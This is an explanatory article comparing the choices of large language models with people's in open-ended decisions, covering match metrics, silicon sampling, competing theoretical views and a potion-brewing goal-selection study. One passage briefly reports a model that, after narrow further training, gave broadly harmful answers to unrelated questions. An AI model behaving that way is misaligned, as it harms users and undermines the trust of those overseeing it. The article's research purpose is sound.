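# How AI models' judgement differs from people's in open-ended decisions

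## What is being compared and what counts as a match

Large language models are computer programs that write text using patterns learned from very large amounts of existing text. People now use them to answer questions and to make decisions, such as what to work on next, how to interpret a vague instruction, or which of two bad options to take. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have started to test whether the models decide as people would, usually by giving a model and a group of people the same task and comparing their choices.

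A person and an AI model each read a list of objects in a room (chairs, pens, a basketball, some dice and a treadmill) and are told only to use them to pass the time. The person might throw the ball at a chair and the model might propose a drawing contest, and neither would be wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Lu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave almost exactly this task to 176 people and to OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

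An open-ended decision task has no single correct answer, and the chooser must decide what to aim for, how to proceed, or both. A model's choices can therefore only be compared with other choices. The human baseline is what people choose when given the same task. Whether a model "matches" that baseline depends heavily on how "match" is defined.

### How a model arrives at a choice

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks one token at random according to those probabilities. This random selection is called sampling. The model then adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. The prompt is the starting text, which contains the instruction and the list of objects. It may also include a persona prompt, which is an instruction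 to answer as a described person would.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The program divides the model's scores for possible next tokens by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Suppose a model gives two one-word answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At temperature 1, it produces them in that proportion. At 0.5, the split becomes 0.69 to 0.31, and at 0 the model gives the more probable answer every time, which hides the original split from an experimenter who looks only at the answers. Researchers can recover the split by reading the probabilities of the answer tokens directly, or by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. Both methods appear in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (2024).

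A model's judgement also depends on its training. A base model has only learned to predict text, and it will continue a passage in almost anyone's voice. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. Nearly everyone who uses a model uses a post-trained one.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "agent" for AI that acts in the world with limited human oversight, whereas a chatbot writes a reply and waits. A program passes the agent model's output to tools such as a web browser or a file system, feeds the results back as text, and lets the model choose the next step, perhaps hundreds of times. Many of these steps are ones nobody specified. A model has a proactive role when it takes such steps or sets its own goals, and its leanings then have consequences that a chatbot's mostly lack.

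### Three ways for a decision to be open

The task with the room of objects leaves the goal open. Other tasks fix the goal but leave the request unclear. For example, an agent told to tidy a customer database before Friday has to work out whether tidying includes deleting old records, and whether to ask first. In a third kind of task, the goal and the request are both clear but values conflict, such as when the old records embarrass the company but a customer may need them for a complaint.

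A single job can involve picking goals, deciding whether to ask for clarification, and weighing a customer's interest against an employer's. Most experiments isolate one of these decisions, and a result about picking goals may not hold for the other two.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Most tests of AI measure capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group, so it tends not to produce the best allocation even though it could.

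The two also behave differently as quantities. More capability never hurts, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Offer someone $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious chooser takes the $10, a reckless one goes for the $500, and only a chooser somewhere in between ends up with the best bet. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write this as a product of two S-shaped curves:

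P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band in which it helps, a sets how steep the edges are, A scales the peak to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. As b₂ goes to infinity, the last factor approaches 1, leaving the ordinary curve for a capability. In their tests, measures of capability and tendency together predicted models' behaviour better than either did alone.

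That formula still assumes a best answer, which an open-ended task doesn't have. There, the experimenter wants to measure the tendency itself, but capability can also affect what a model chooses. A model that keeps choosing an easy goal may prefer easy goals or may be unable to learn the hard ones, and its choices alone don't show which. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let people and models decide which of six potions to learn to brew. They ended with a surprise test to measure what each participant had learned separately from what it had chosen.

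### Four standards of match

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" systems, which score as well as people do, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's errors, uncertainty and variation in answers across a population. Only the second idea makes much sense for open-ended tasks. It can be divided into four standards: the same average answer, the same spread of answers, resemblance to some individual person, and the same reasons or weights.

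**The same average** is the easiest kind of match to achieve and the most likely to mislead. If people rate how much risk they would accept on a scale from 0 to 10, and half say 2 and half say 8, their average is 5. A model that always answers 5 matches that average exactly, even though no person answered 5.

**The same spread**, or distributional match, asks for agreement in the whole pattern of choices. Suppose that 100 people choose between two options and split 60 to 40, and that a model, asked 100 times, picks the majority option 100 times. It agrees with the majority. The usual measure of the gap in spread is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions:

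TV = ½ (|0.6 − 1.0| + |0.4 − 0.0|) = 0.4

The scale runs from 0, when the two spreads of answers are identical, to 1, when they have no answers in common. A value of 0.4 means that 40 of the model's 100 answers would have to change for its spread to match the human one.

A fair coin does much better on this measure, with a distance of 0.1, although its result has nothing to do with the question. The order reverses when the score is how often each correctly guesses the choice of one person drawn at random from the hundred. The model that always gives the majority answer is right 60% of the time and the coin 50%. A model that reproduced the 60-to-40 split would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Counting correct guesses therefore favours a model that never gives the minority answer over one that matches how people split.

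Entropy measures how evenly choices fall across the options, whichever options those are:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of choices that each option gets. It is 0 when one option takes everything, so the unanimous model scores 0 and the 60-to-40 crowd scores 0.67. The maximum comes when all options are equally popular, and for six options it is ln 6, about 1.79. Entropy says nothing about which option leads: a 40-to-60 split has the same entropy as a 60-to-40 one. It also matters whose choices go into the sum. Molinaro and colleagues compute it over one chooser's successive picks, which shows how varied each individual is. A crowd can have high entropy while every person in it does the same thing all day.

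*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) points out that total variation ignores the order of the options. If everybody answers "strongly agree", a model that always picks "agree" and one that always picks "strongly disagree" both get a distance of 1. Wasserstein distance takes the order into account by measuring how far the model's answers have to move along the scale to match people's.

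Total variation and Wasserstein distance can give different impressions of the same model. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models, each in a base and a post-trained version, answer 59 survey questions on economics as interviewees. The largest base model, Olmo-3 32B, differed from the distribution of people's answers by 0.27 in total variation, about the same as a guess that gives every option an equal share, but it clearly beat that guess by Wasserstein distance. Its post-trained version did worse than the guess on both measures, with a total variation of 0.43, and its answers bunched together even at a temperature of 1.5. However, when the researchers asked the models to state what percentage of people would choose each answer, the post-trained version came closer than the base version, at 0.19 against 0.22. Estimating how people's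 answers are distributed is a separate ability from reproducing that distribution, so a study should state which one it tested.

People disagree with one another, so the distance between a model and people should be compared with the distance between two groups of people. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compared the labels that people and models gave to political text. Human labels differed from other human labels by 0.45 on average. Four single models differed from the human labels by 0.57 to 0.59, and the models as an ensemble differed by 0.49. The ensemble's 0.49 looks fairly good here because people differed from one another by almost as much, but it would be very poor on a question where two groups of people differed by 0.05.

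A model can match the spread of people's answers without showing **resemblance to some individual**. Suppose 100 people answer the same two questions, and 60 of them answer A to both while 40 answer B to both. A model that samples each answer independently at 60 to 40 matches the spread on each question. But in an average of 48 runs out of 100, it will give one A and one B, which none of the people did. Molinaro and colleagues check for this by treating each chooser as a point in a space of several measures and comparing how far each model run lies from the nearest human with how far humans lie from each other. A model can also resemble a real person but fail to match the spread, if it answers like that same person in every run.

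**The same reasons or weights** is the hardest standard to check, because weights can't be observed directly and two choosers can agree without sharing them. Suppose a fancy jam is 2 points better in quality than a plain one and costs $3 more. A shopper who gives quality a weight of 2 and price a weight of 1 buys it (4 − 3 = 1), and so does a shopper with weights of 5 and 3 (10 − 9 = 1). If the price difference rises to $3.50, the first shopper still buys the fancy jam but the second doesn't.

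*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested 12 models for weights of this kind, using a large set of product choices. According to the theory it used, a cue such as "this is a treat" makes a person care more about quality and less about price. All 12 models chose the premium product more often after such cues, as people do. But among the ten models whose weights could be estimated, both weights moved in the predicted direction for only 26% of the pairings of a model with a type of cue. The models were compared with a theory supported by earlier consumer studies, not with people who took the same test, so some of the mismatch could be due to errors in the theory.

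### What can spoil a comparison

Some benchmarks of human-like judgement score models against answers chosen by the designers rather than answers collected from people. When Ying and colleagues gave items from nine such benchmarks to 117 people, the people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip, so a model that scored 100% on that task would disagree with people more often than it agreed with them.

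When a comparison includes people, it matters who they were. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working under the same instructions and with the same tools as the model. Lu and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the potion study used university students. Both are convenience samples, so a headline about "people" may describe only one of these groups. The human and model data can also come from different years, and opinions change over time. The survey answers that Grief-Albert and colleagues used come from 2019, while their models learned from text that runs into 2024 and 2025.

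People and models also rarely get the task in the same form. People in the potion study clicked on pictures on a screen, while the models read a text version. Molinaro and colleagues later connected a newer model, GPT-5.4, to the on-screen game and reached the same conclusions, but few studies include such a check. Payment is harder to equalise. The room study paid people about £6.40 an hour, and the potion study offered no extra reward for learning a recipe. A bored participant has a reason to pick something quick, and nobody knows what the equivalent would be for a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited and how their test differed from the model's, all of which studies in other fields could also report.

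Models can favour an answer because of its position in the list, and a study that uses one fixed order cannot separate this effect from a real preference. Sun and colleagues presented every pair of options in both orders. Grief-Albert and colleagues instead let the models answer in free text and had another model sort the replies into categories, which avoids the order problem but introduces some sorting errors.

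Textbooks and papers describe classic psychology tasks and their results, so a model trained on them can also match people by repeating the published answer, without having the same tendency itself. Rewording the task helps a little. Molinaro and colleagues reran their game with invented words such as "daxes" and "blickets" in place of potions and ingredients, which removed the familiar story but kept the underlying structure.

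The last mistake is to count runs as people. Fifty runs of one model all come from a single source, so they aren't equivalent to a sample of fifty people. They can show that this model, with this prompt and temperature, differs from a human sample, but they provide very little evidence about models in general. More runs can make matters worse. Suppose that 60% of people would say yes to something and that a model says yes 70% of the time. If a researcher uses the model's answers to estimate the human figure, the usual 95% margin of error after 25 runs is about 18 percentage points either way, which includes the true figure of 60%. After 1,000 runs the margin is under 3 points and excludes 60%, so the researcher becomes more confident in a wrong estimate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) uses the gap between real and simulated answers to calculate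 how many simulated answers a researcher can safely use. For yes-or-no questions, it interprets that number as how many real people the model can stand in for.

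## Three views of how model and human choices relate

Asking how many people a model can replace only makes sense if it can replace some, and researchers disagree about whether it can. Those who hold the stand-in view expect a model trained on human text to choose much as people do. Those who hold the own-pattern view expect each model to have its own steady tendencies, which researchers can measure without first deciding how human those tendencies are. On the embodiment view, models choose differently from people because they have no body, no needs and nothing to lose. Few authors hold any of these views in a pure form, and some combine parts of two.

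### The stand-in view

People often write about choices. Shoppers explain why they returned something, workers describe how they negotiated a job offer, and novelists write about characters who marry the wrong person. A language model that predicts such text well has to predict the choices in it.

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) applies this argument to economics. It calls the model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational chooser of economic theory. In its account, models learn about people from two kinds of text. Research papers and textbooks state patterns of behaviour directly, for example that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, while ordinary text shows people behaving in these ways. The paper's oldest examples are from the Bible, including a buyer in Proverbs who criticises the goods and then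 boasts about the purchase.

The way models learn gives the argument its next step. During training, a model pays a penalty of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 60% of writers in some situation go on to say yes and 40% say no. A model that gives "yes" a probability of q then pays, on average:

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

If 60% of people answer "yes", a model's expected log loss is lowest, at 0.67, when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.98, even though "yes" is the more common answer. Training on text therefore rewards a model for matching the real split rather than for choosing the majority answer. Horton and colleagues add that post-training helps, because it makes models follow instructions such as "you are a libertarian".

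The people who write online are not a cross-section of the public, however. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, proposed a correction that they call silicon sampling. They took the age, race, income and politics of real survey respondents, wrote each set up as a short first-person backstory, and had OpenAI's GPT-3 continue the text as that person. In symbols:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) · P(backstory)

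The first factor comes from the model and the second from the survey. Suppose a model backs a candidate 80% of the time when given a rural backstory and 30% of the time when given an urban one. If a fifth of its training text came from rural writers, its overall support would be 40%. If half of the real voters are rural, the corrected figure is 55%.

The correction only works if the model's answers for each backstory are right. Argyle and colleagues call this property algorithmic fidelity, and ask for four kinds of evidence before anyone relies on it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's text from people's, and should be able to guess the backstory from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the backstory and show the same links between attitudes, background and behaviour as human data. Argyle and colleagues don't set a pass mark or claim that a model can simulate a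 particular person.

In their first test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then paid 2,873 people to judge 7,675 of these lists. The judges thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. These rates are very close, but four words give a judge little evidence, and describing a party is quite different from making a decision.

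In a 1986 study, about 82% of people thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues put the same case to GPT-4 with six political personas and four price rises, 100 times for each combination. Socialist personas objected more than libertarian ones, and bigger rises drew more objections. The pattern held when the case was translated into other languages and when the goods were changed, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 was simply recalling the 1986 paper. But in about half of the combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times.

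In another experiment, 43 models chose which of two applicants to hire as a dishwasher. A minimum wage of $15 an hour raised the hired worker's pay by about $1.30 and shifted hiring slightly towards more experienced applicants, the same direction as in a field experiment with real employers.

Horton and colleagues treat such simulations as a kind of theory, a cheap way to find ideas that researchers must then test on people. They disclose that Horton advises the AI company Anthropic and that all three authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which provides the simulation software.

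Results since then have been mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial success, in which models wrote free-text reactions to personal-care products and a program converted these into ratings. Across 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses, the ratings ranked the products about 90% as reliably as people do when asked twice. On a European social survey, simulated and real country averages had a median correlation of −0.03, which rose to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches for some outcomes and distorted groups in others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried a fast and a slow method with a newer model, GPT-5.4, and both gave samples that differed meaningfully from the human ones.

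One reason may lie in the argument's training step. The penalty above favours the right split while a model learns to predict text, but post-training then optimises for something else. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a post-trained model correctly described a 70-to-30 split when asked, but gave the same answer in all 200 calls when asked to draw one answer at a time. The GPT-3 of 2020 was a base model, so the results of Argyle and colleagues don't automatically carry over to post-trained models.

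Researchers using a model also make choices that a survey of people doesn't involve. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four of them: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and the method of collecting ratings. A researcher who tries many combinations and reports only the best one will overstate how closely the model matches people. One response to these problems is to train a model directly on human choices, as Centaur's developers did with data from psychology experiments.

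### Models as judges of what is interesting

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed having models decide what a learning program should try next, which is a more open task than answering a survey question that somebody else wrote.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a program that keeps acquiring new skills without a person choosing them. Such programs usually practise whatever they are currently getting better or worse at, which rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard, but not pointless ones. A robot could rearrange cutlery in slightly new patterns forever and improve at each. Researchers had tried to write formulas for novelty, but programs scored well on them with trivial variations. People can recognise an interesting task even though they can't define one, and they write constantly about what interests and bores them. Zhang and colleagues therefore concluded that a model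 trained on that writing already has a usable notion of what people find interesting, and that researchers can ask it which tasks are interesting.

The researchers tested the idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They counted 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, mostly repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the program could never do. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 sorted tasks into interesting and boring. The program became a thousand times less likely to practise a task that GPT-3 had classified as boring.

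| How the program picked tasks | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By its own progress | 55 | 9 |
| By progress, with GPT-3's filter | 82 | 14 |

GPT-3's filter did almost as well as one built from the researchers' own list. This is good evidence that the method helps a program learn, but much weaker evidence that the model shares human taste, because the researchers decided what counted as boring and nobody asked a sample of people to rank the tasks. Most people would probably agree that collecting seven pieces of wood is no more interesting than collecting six, but the choice that matters in an open-ended decision is between two quite different projects, which is harder.

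The follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), relies more heavily on the assumption. A model invents new tasks, and a second check compares each one with the most similar earlier tasks to judge whether it is interestingly new. If the model's judgement of what is interesting differs slightly from people's, the difference can carry over from each round of tasks to the next. Molinaro and colleagues point out that no one had tested the assumption by comparing how models and people select goals over time, so they ran the potion study.

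### The own-pattern view

A mixed record of matches between models and people can also suggest that researchers have been asking the wrong question. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares giving a model a human personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor onto a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but that number doesn't mean what it would mean for a person.

Their argument concerns how such tests work. A psychologist can't observe extraversion, so the test infers it from answers to several questions. The standard model for the answer to question i is:

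Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the person's true level of the trait, λᵢ is how strongly the trait affects that answer, αᵢ is a baseline, and εᵢ is noise. Psychologists estimate α and λ from a large human sample. The score means the same thing in another group only if people with the same level of the trait would answer the same way in both groups. This condition is called measurement invariance, and we cannot assume that it holds for a model.

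A personality test might ask for agreement from 1 to 5 with "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", then reverse the second answer before averaging, so that a 4 becomes a 2. A program that answers 4 to everything would average 3. Human averages on one widely used test run from 2.89 to 3.66, so the program's score looks like an ordinary person's even though its answers contradict each other. Sühr and colleagues report that some post-trained models show this pattern. They want researchers to build tests for models from scratch, measuring traits that may overlap with human ones or be entirely new.

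*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) is less strict and proposes applying the methods economists use on people to models. The code and training data of commercial models are often secret, and even an open model is hard to understand from its parameters, but anyone can observe what a model chooses. Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices without claiming to know what goes on in their heads. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) similarly contrasts explaining a model's internals with predicting and shaping what an agent does in context.

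Suppose a model can divide money between itself and a partner, and acts as though it gives the partner's payoff a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. It chooses $5 each over $6 for itself and $2 for the partner. The uneven split is worth 6 − 4w and the even one is worth 5, so w must be above 0.25. It then chooses $8 for itself and $2 for the partner over $5 each. The $8 split is worth 8 − 6w, so w must be below 0.5. The researcher can now predict that the model will choose $7 for itself and $3 for the partner over $5 each, since 7 − 4w is more than 5 for any w below 0.5. If it doesn't, the estimate was wrong or the weight isn't stable.

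This approach depends on how stable the inferred objective is. *AI Behavioral Science* acknowledges that the objective holds only for the contexts and prompts used to infer it, and that nobody yet knows whether models are more or less stable than people in this respect. It recommends that researchers report the whole spread of answers and repeat each question in many wordings, which is far easier with a model than with a person. A company can also update its model between two tests without telling anyone, so findings about commercial models should state when the model was tested.

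A model may not have one consistent pattern of choices. In a study that *AI Behavioral Science* cites, researchers trained a model further on a narrow task and found that its answers to unrelated questions became broadly harmful. An objective inferred before that training would have been a poor guide to its answers afterwards. If small changes in wording routinely had such large effects, the model would have no consistent pattern to measure.

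The product choices that Sun and colleagues studied are more encouraging for this view. Doubling the relative price of the premium product lowered the share of premium choices by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised that share by 44 points. The models responded sensibly to price and quality, but context seldom changed the weight they gave each in the way the theory predicts for people.

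Someone who wants a model to act on their behalf still needs to know whether it would do what they would do, and they can't learn that from a description of the model alone. Most holders of the own-pattern view accept this. *AI Behavioral Science* even recommends simulated people as a research tool, provided that researchers can check them against human data, and advises less confidence the further a study moves from settings where someone has checked them.

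### The embodiment view

The other two views leave largely unexplained where human goals come from. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch gave an influential answer in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They argued that a creature perceives in order to act, rather than first building a neutral picture of the world and then deciding what to do. In their view, the habits that link its senses to its movements shape what it notices and how it thinks.

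They drew on an experiment in which pairs of kittens grew up in the dark except for sessions in the light. In those sessions, one kitten walked about and pulled the other in a basket, so both saw much the same things. Afterwards the walkers behaved normally, while the passengers bumped into objects and fell off edges. Seeing had not been enough to teach the passengers how to act on what they saw. By the same argument, the treadmill in the last section's room of objects looks different to somebody with tired legs, and a list of words leaves out that difference.

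The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that bodily feelings help people decide. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people connect the feelings that follow good and bad outcomes with the choices that led to them. When a similar choice comes up, the feeling returns, or the brain simulates it, and it marks some options as dangerous or attractive before the person compares them carefully. The person can then reason about the few that remain.

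Damasio based this on patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain that connects emotion with decisions. One patient, offered two dates for an appointment, spent almost half an hour listing reasons for and against each. When Damasio suggested the second, the patient agreed at once. His intelligence was intact, but he didn't sense that the choice wasn't worth the time.

Damasio's group built a card game to test the idea. Two decks paid $100 a card but lost a net $250 for every ten cards, and two paid $50 a card but gained a net $250. Healthy players moved to the better decks and began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad one. The patients kept choosing the bad decks and didn't sweat beforehand. The group took this to mean that bodily reactions guide people's choices before they know why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more carefully and found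 that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The game is therefore stronger evidence that emotion and decisions are linked than that feelings come before knowledge.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to current AI systems. A child learns how objects and people behave by acting on them to meet needs, and later attaches words to that knowledge. Someone who hears "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile" already knows how cups break and how their owner might feel. AI developers often work in the opposite order, and build even robot controllers on top of language models. On this account, a robot body wouldn't be enough without long experience of acting for oneself. The account leaves open whether developers could one day give AI systems that experience.

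The most detailed contrast with language models comes from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They divide judgement into seven stages and describe a difference, or "fault line", at each: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and value. Several of these bear directly on open-ended decisions:

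- **Grounding.** People hear a tone of voice and see a face, whereas a model may get only a transcript. It could read "say that again and see what happens" as a neutral remark.
- **Motivation.** Emotions and goals tell people what matters, and some of those goals go back to fear of death and the instinct for self-preservation. Post-training can make a model behave as though it had preferences, but on the authors' account this doesn't give it any.
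- **Metacognition.** A person can notice their own doubt and decline to judge. The authors regard a model's "I'm not sure" as one more likely sentence, with no doubt behind it.
- **Value.** A bad decision can cost a person a friend or a job, and nothing comparable happens to a model.

The embodiment argument is that bodily needs give people goals, feelings left by past consequences narrow their options, and future consequences make them careful. Text records people's decisions but only some of their causes. On this view, models' choices should most resemble people's when the text contains nearly everything relevant to the decision, and least resemble them when hunger, fatigue, fear or regret would have determined what a person chose.

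Some holders of this view do not go as far as that prediction. Quattrociocchi and colleagues maintain that a model's judgement differs from a person's even when the two give the same answer. This may be true, but comparing choices could not confirm or refute it. They argue from existing research, not a new experiment, and some of their examples have little to do with bodies. In one, a model refused to allow the harassment of a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted the torture of a woman for the same purpose. They themselves link this to post-training.

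Defenders of text can cite *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which found that models organise concepts in ways that help predict human judgements of similarity. But having a human-like concept of fire is different from being afraid of it.

### Why intuition might mislead people about models

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that fluency and confidence lose their value as signs of knowledge when the writer is a model, which can write just as smoothly when it is wrong. People rely on these signs in everyday life because someone who speaks fluently and confidently often does know the subject. In a mock trial they cite, jurors found confident witnesses more credible and more expert. They use the term "epistemia" for a condition in which an answer's plausibility takes the place of checking it. They think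 it persists even when the answer is correct, since the reader still hasn't checked it.

The same habit could mislead someone who tries to predict a model's choices. A reader who sees a thoughtful paragraph imagines the kind of person who would write it, and expects the model's next decision to be one that person would make. Molinaro and colleagues likewise warn that human-like language leads people to credit chatbots with human features they lack. But the evidence from courtrooms and similar studies is about whether people believe a statement. Finding out whether people also mispredict what a model will do requires experiments in which they try to predict its choices.

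The claim doesn't strictly depend on bodies. Intuition learned from other people could fail with any unfamiliar chooser, so people who hold the own-pattern view can accept the claim too. They would add that the remedy is to collect data on the model. If the stand-in view is right, intuition should work fairly well, because asking what a person would do is a good way to guess what a model will do.

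### What each view predicts

The papers above don't cover every kind of open-ended decision, so some of the predictions below extend their arguments. We would expect gaps between models and people under both the own-pattern and embodiment views, so finding a gap doesn't show which is right. It helps more to know where the gap is largest. The embodiment view gains support if the gap grows with the importance of bodily needs and personal risk, and the own-pattern view does if the gap changes mainly from one model or training method to another.

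| | Stand-in view | Own-pattern view | Embodiment view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goals** | The same mix as people's, if the prompt describes who is choosing | Steady favourites that vary by model | Goals that suit the words of the task but miss needs such as rest |
| **Ambiguity** | Models ask or act when people would | Each model has its own habit of asking or acting | Models overlook cues and dangers that people would feel |
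| **Trade-offs** | Human weights, including human biases | Consistent weights that may not be human | The largest gaps where people fear harm, loss or regret |
| **Spread** | Close to a population's, given varied personas | Specific to each model, and often narrow | Narrower than people's, whose bodies and lives differ |
| **Predictability** | Good, by asking what a person would do | Good, from the model's own past choices | Poor by intuition, even when the answers sound human |

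## Do models choose the same goals as people?

If models can stand in for people, a model that is free to choose its own goals should choose roughly the same mix of goals as people do. Molinaro and colleagues tested this with their potion game, and Lu and colleagues tested it with their list of objects in a room. The answers about the room are more detailed but harder to score than the choices in the potion game, where the player has only six goals to choose from.

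### The potion game

In each round, the player picks one of six potions to brew and then adds ingredients in order. Four of the potions need two ingredients and the other two need four. The flask fills only if the recipe is right, and the recipes never change. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes, because the player has four options for the first ingredient and three for the second. A four-ingredient potion has 24. One of the four-ingredient recipes consists of two of the two-ingredient recipes joined together, but the player has to discover this.

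The game starts with 12 practice rounds, in which the program assigns each potion twice. The player then chooses freely which potion to make for 144 rounds, split into six blocks of 24. In a surprise final test, the player has to make each potion four times without feedback, along with two new potions whose recipes follow from the others. A player who chose the same potion in every free round may have a perfect record before the test but will fail most of it.

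Molinaro and colleagues compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, whose developers trained it on human choices. The models' prompt repeated the rules in every round and listed everything that had happened so far. The averages were:

| Player | Success in free rounds | Success on the test (six known potions) | Chose a two-ingredient potion | Chose the same potion as last time | Goal entropy | Effective number of goals |
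|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.67 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.51 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| Centaur | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 1.41 | 4.1 |

The last column is e raised to the power of the goal entropy. It is the number of equally popular potions that would produce that entropy. A player who divides the rounds evenly among all six potions has a value of 6, and one who always brews the same potion has a value of 1. The figures are approximate because each entropy is an average over many players.

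GPT-5 typically found a recipe that worked and then brewed the same potion until the end. It succeeded in more than twice as many free rounds as people did, but in only 22% of test rounds, compared with 64% for people. A player who knew one two-ingredient recipe and guessed the other five would also score 22% on average, so GPT-5 seems to have learned about one recipe per game.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same goal entropy as GPT-5, but for a different reason. In every run, its favourite potion was the first one on the list, and it kept choosing that potion although it hardly ever brewed it successfully. On average, Claude chose two-ingredient potions 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people, but these similar averages hide a difference. Because the order of the list varied between runs, Claude chose almost nothing but two-ingredient potions in some runs and almost none in others,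 while people's individual figures lay much closer to their average.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came much closer to people. It divided its rounds among most of the potions and learned all six recipes in nearly every run. Neither its average nor its spread differed significantly from people's on four of the study's nine measures: how often it chose the easier potions, how often it repeated a potion, how often it cycled through all six, and how well it worked out the two new recipes. No other model matched people this closely on more than one measure. Fifty runs could miss a small difference, but this is the best evidence in the study that models can stand in for people. Google built Gemini as a general-purpose assistant, and its choice of goals was closer to people's than Centaur's was.

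But Gemini had higher success rates and lower goal entropy than people. It also searched differently. People often tried ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen (first and second, first and third, and so on), so they didn't have to remember every failed recipe. They did this about 13 times per game on average, while no model averaged more than four. The models had less need for this method because they could read the full record of past rounds, but they used it even less when the researchers cut the record to as few as 12 rounds.

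All five models also failed the test of resembling any individual person, because their runs were unusually far from even the nearest person. Even Gemini, which matched people on several individual measures, had a combination of results that no one in the sample had.

### Why people move on to another potion

People received no extra reward for learning all six recipes. Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, who introduced the game in *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (2024), asked why people continued. Visible improvement is one possible motive, but people can also make progress without it. Someone trying to open a combination lock by trial and error, for example, rules out a combination with each failed attempt but shows no improvement until the lock opens.

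The paper calls this hidden kind of improvement latent learning progress. It tracks how much of the search remains:

remaining search = 1 − (recipes tried ÷ recipes possible)

The remaining search drops to 0 as soon as the player finds the recipe. After nine different wrong attempts at a two-ingredient potion, a player's success rate is still zero, but the remaining search has fallen from 1 to 0.25.

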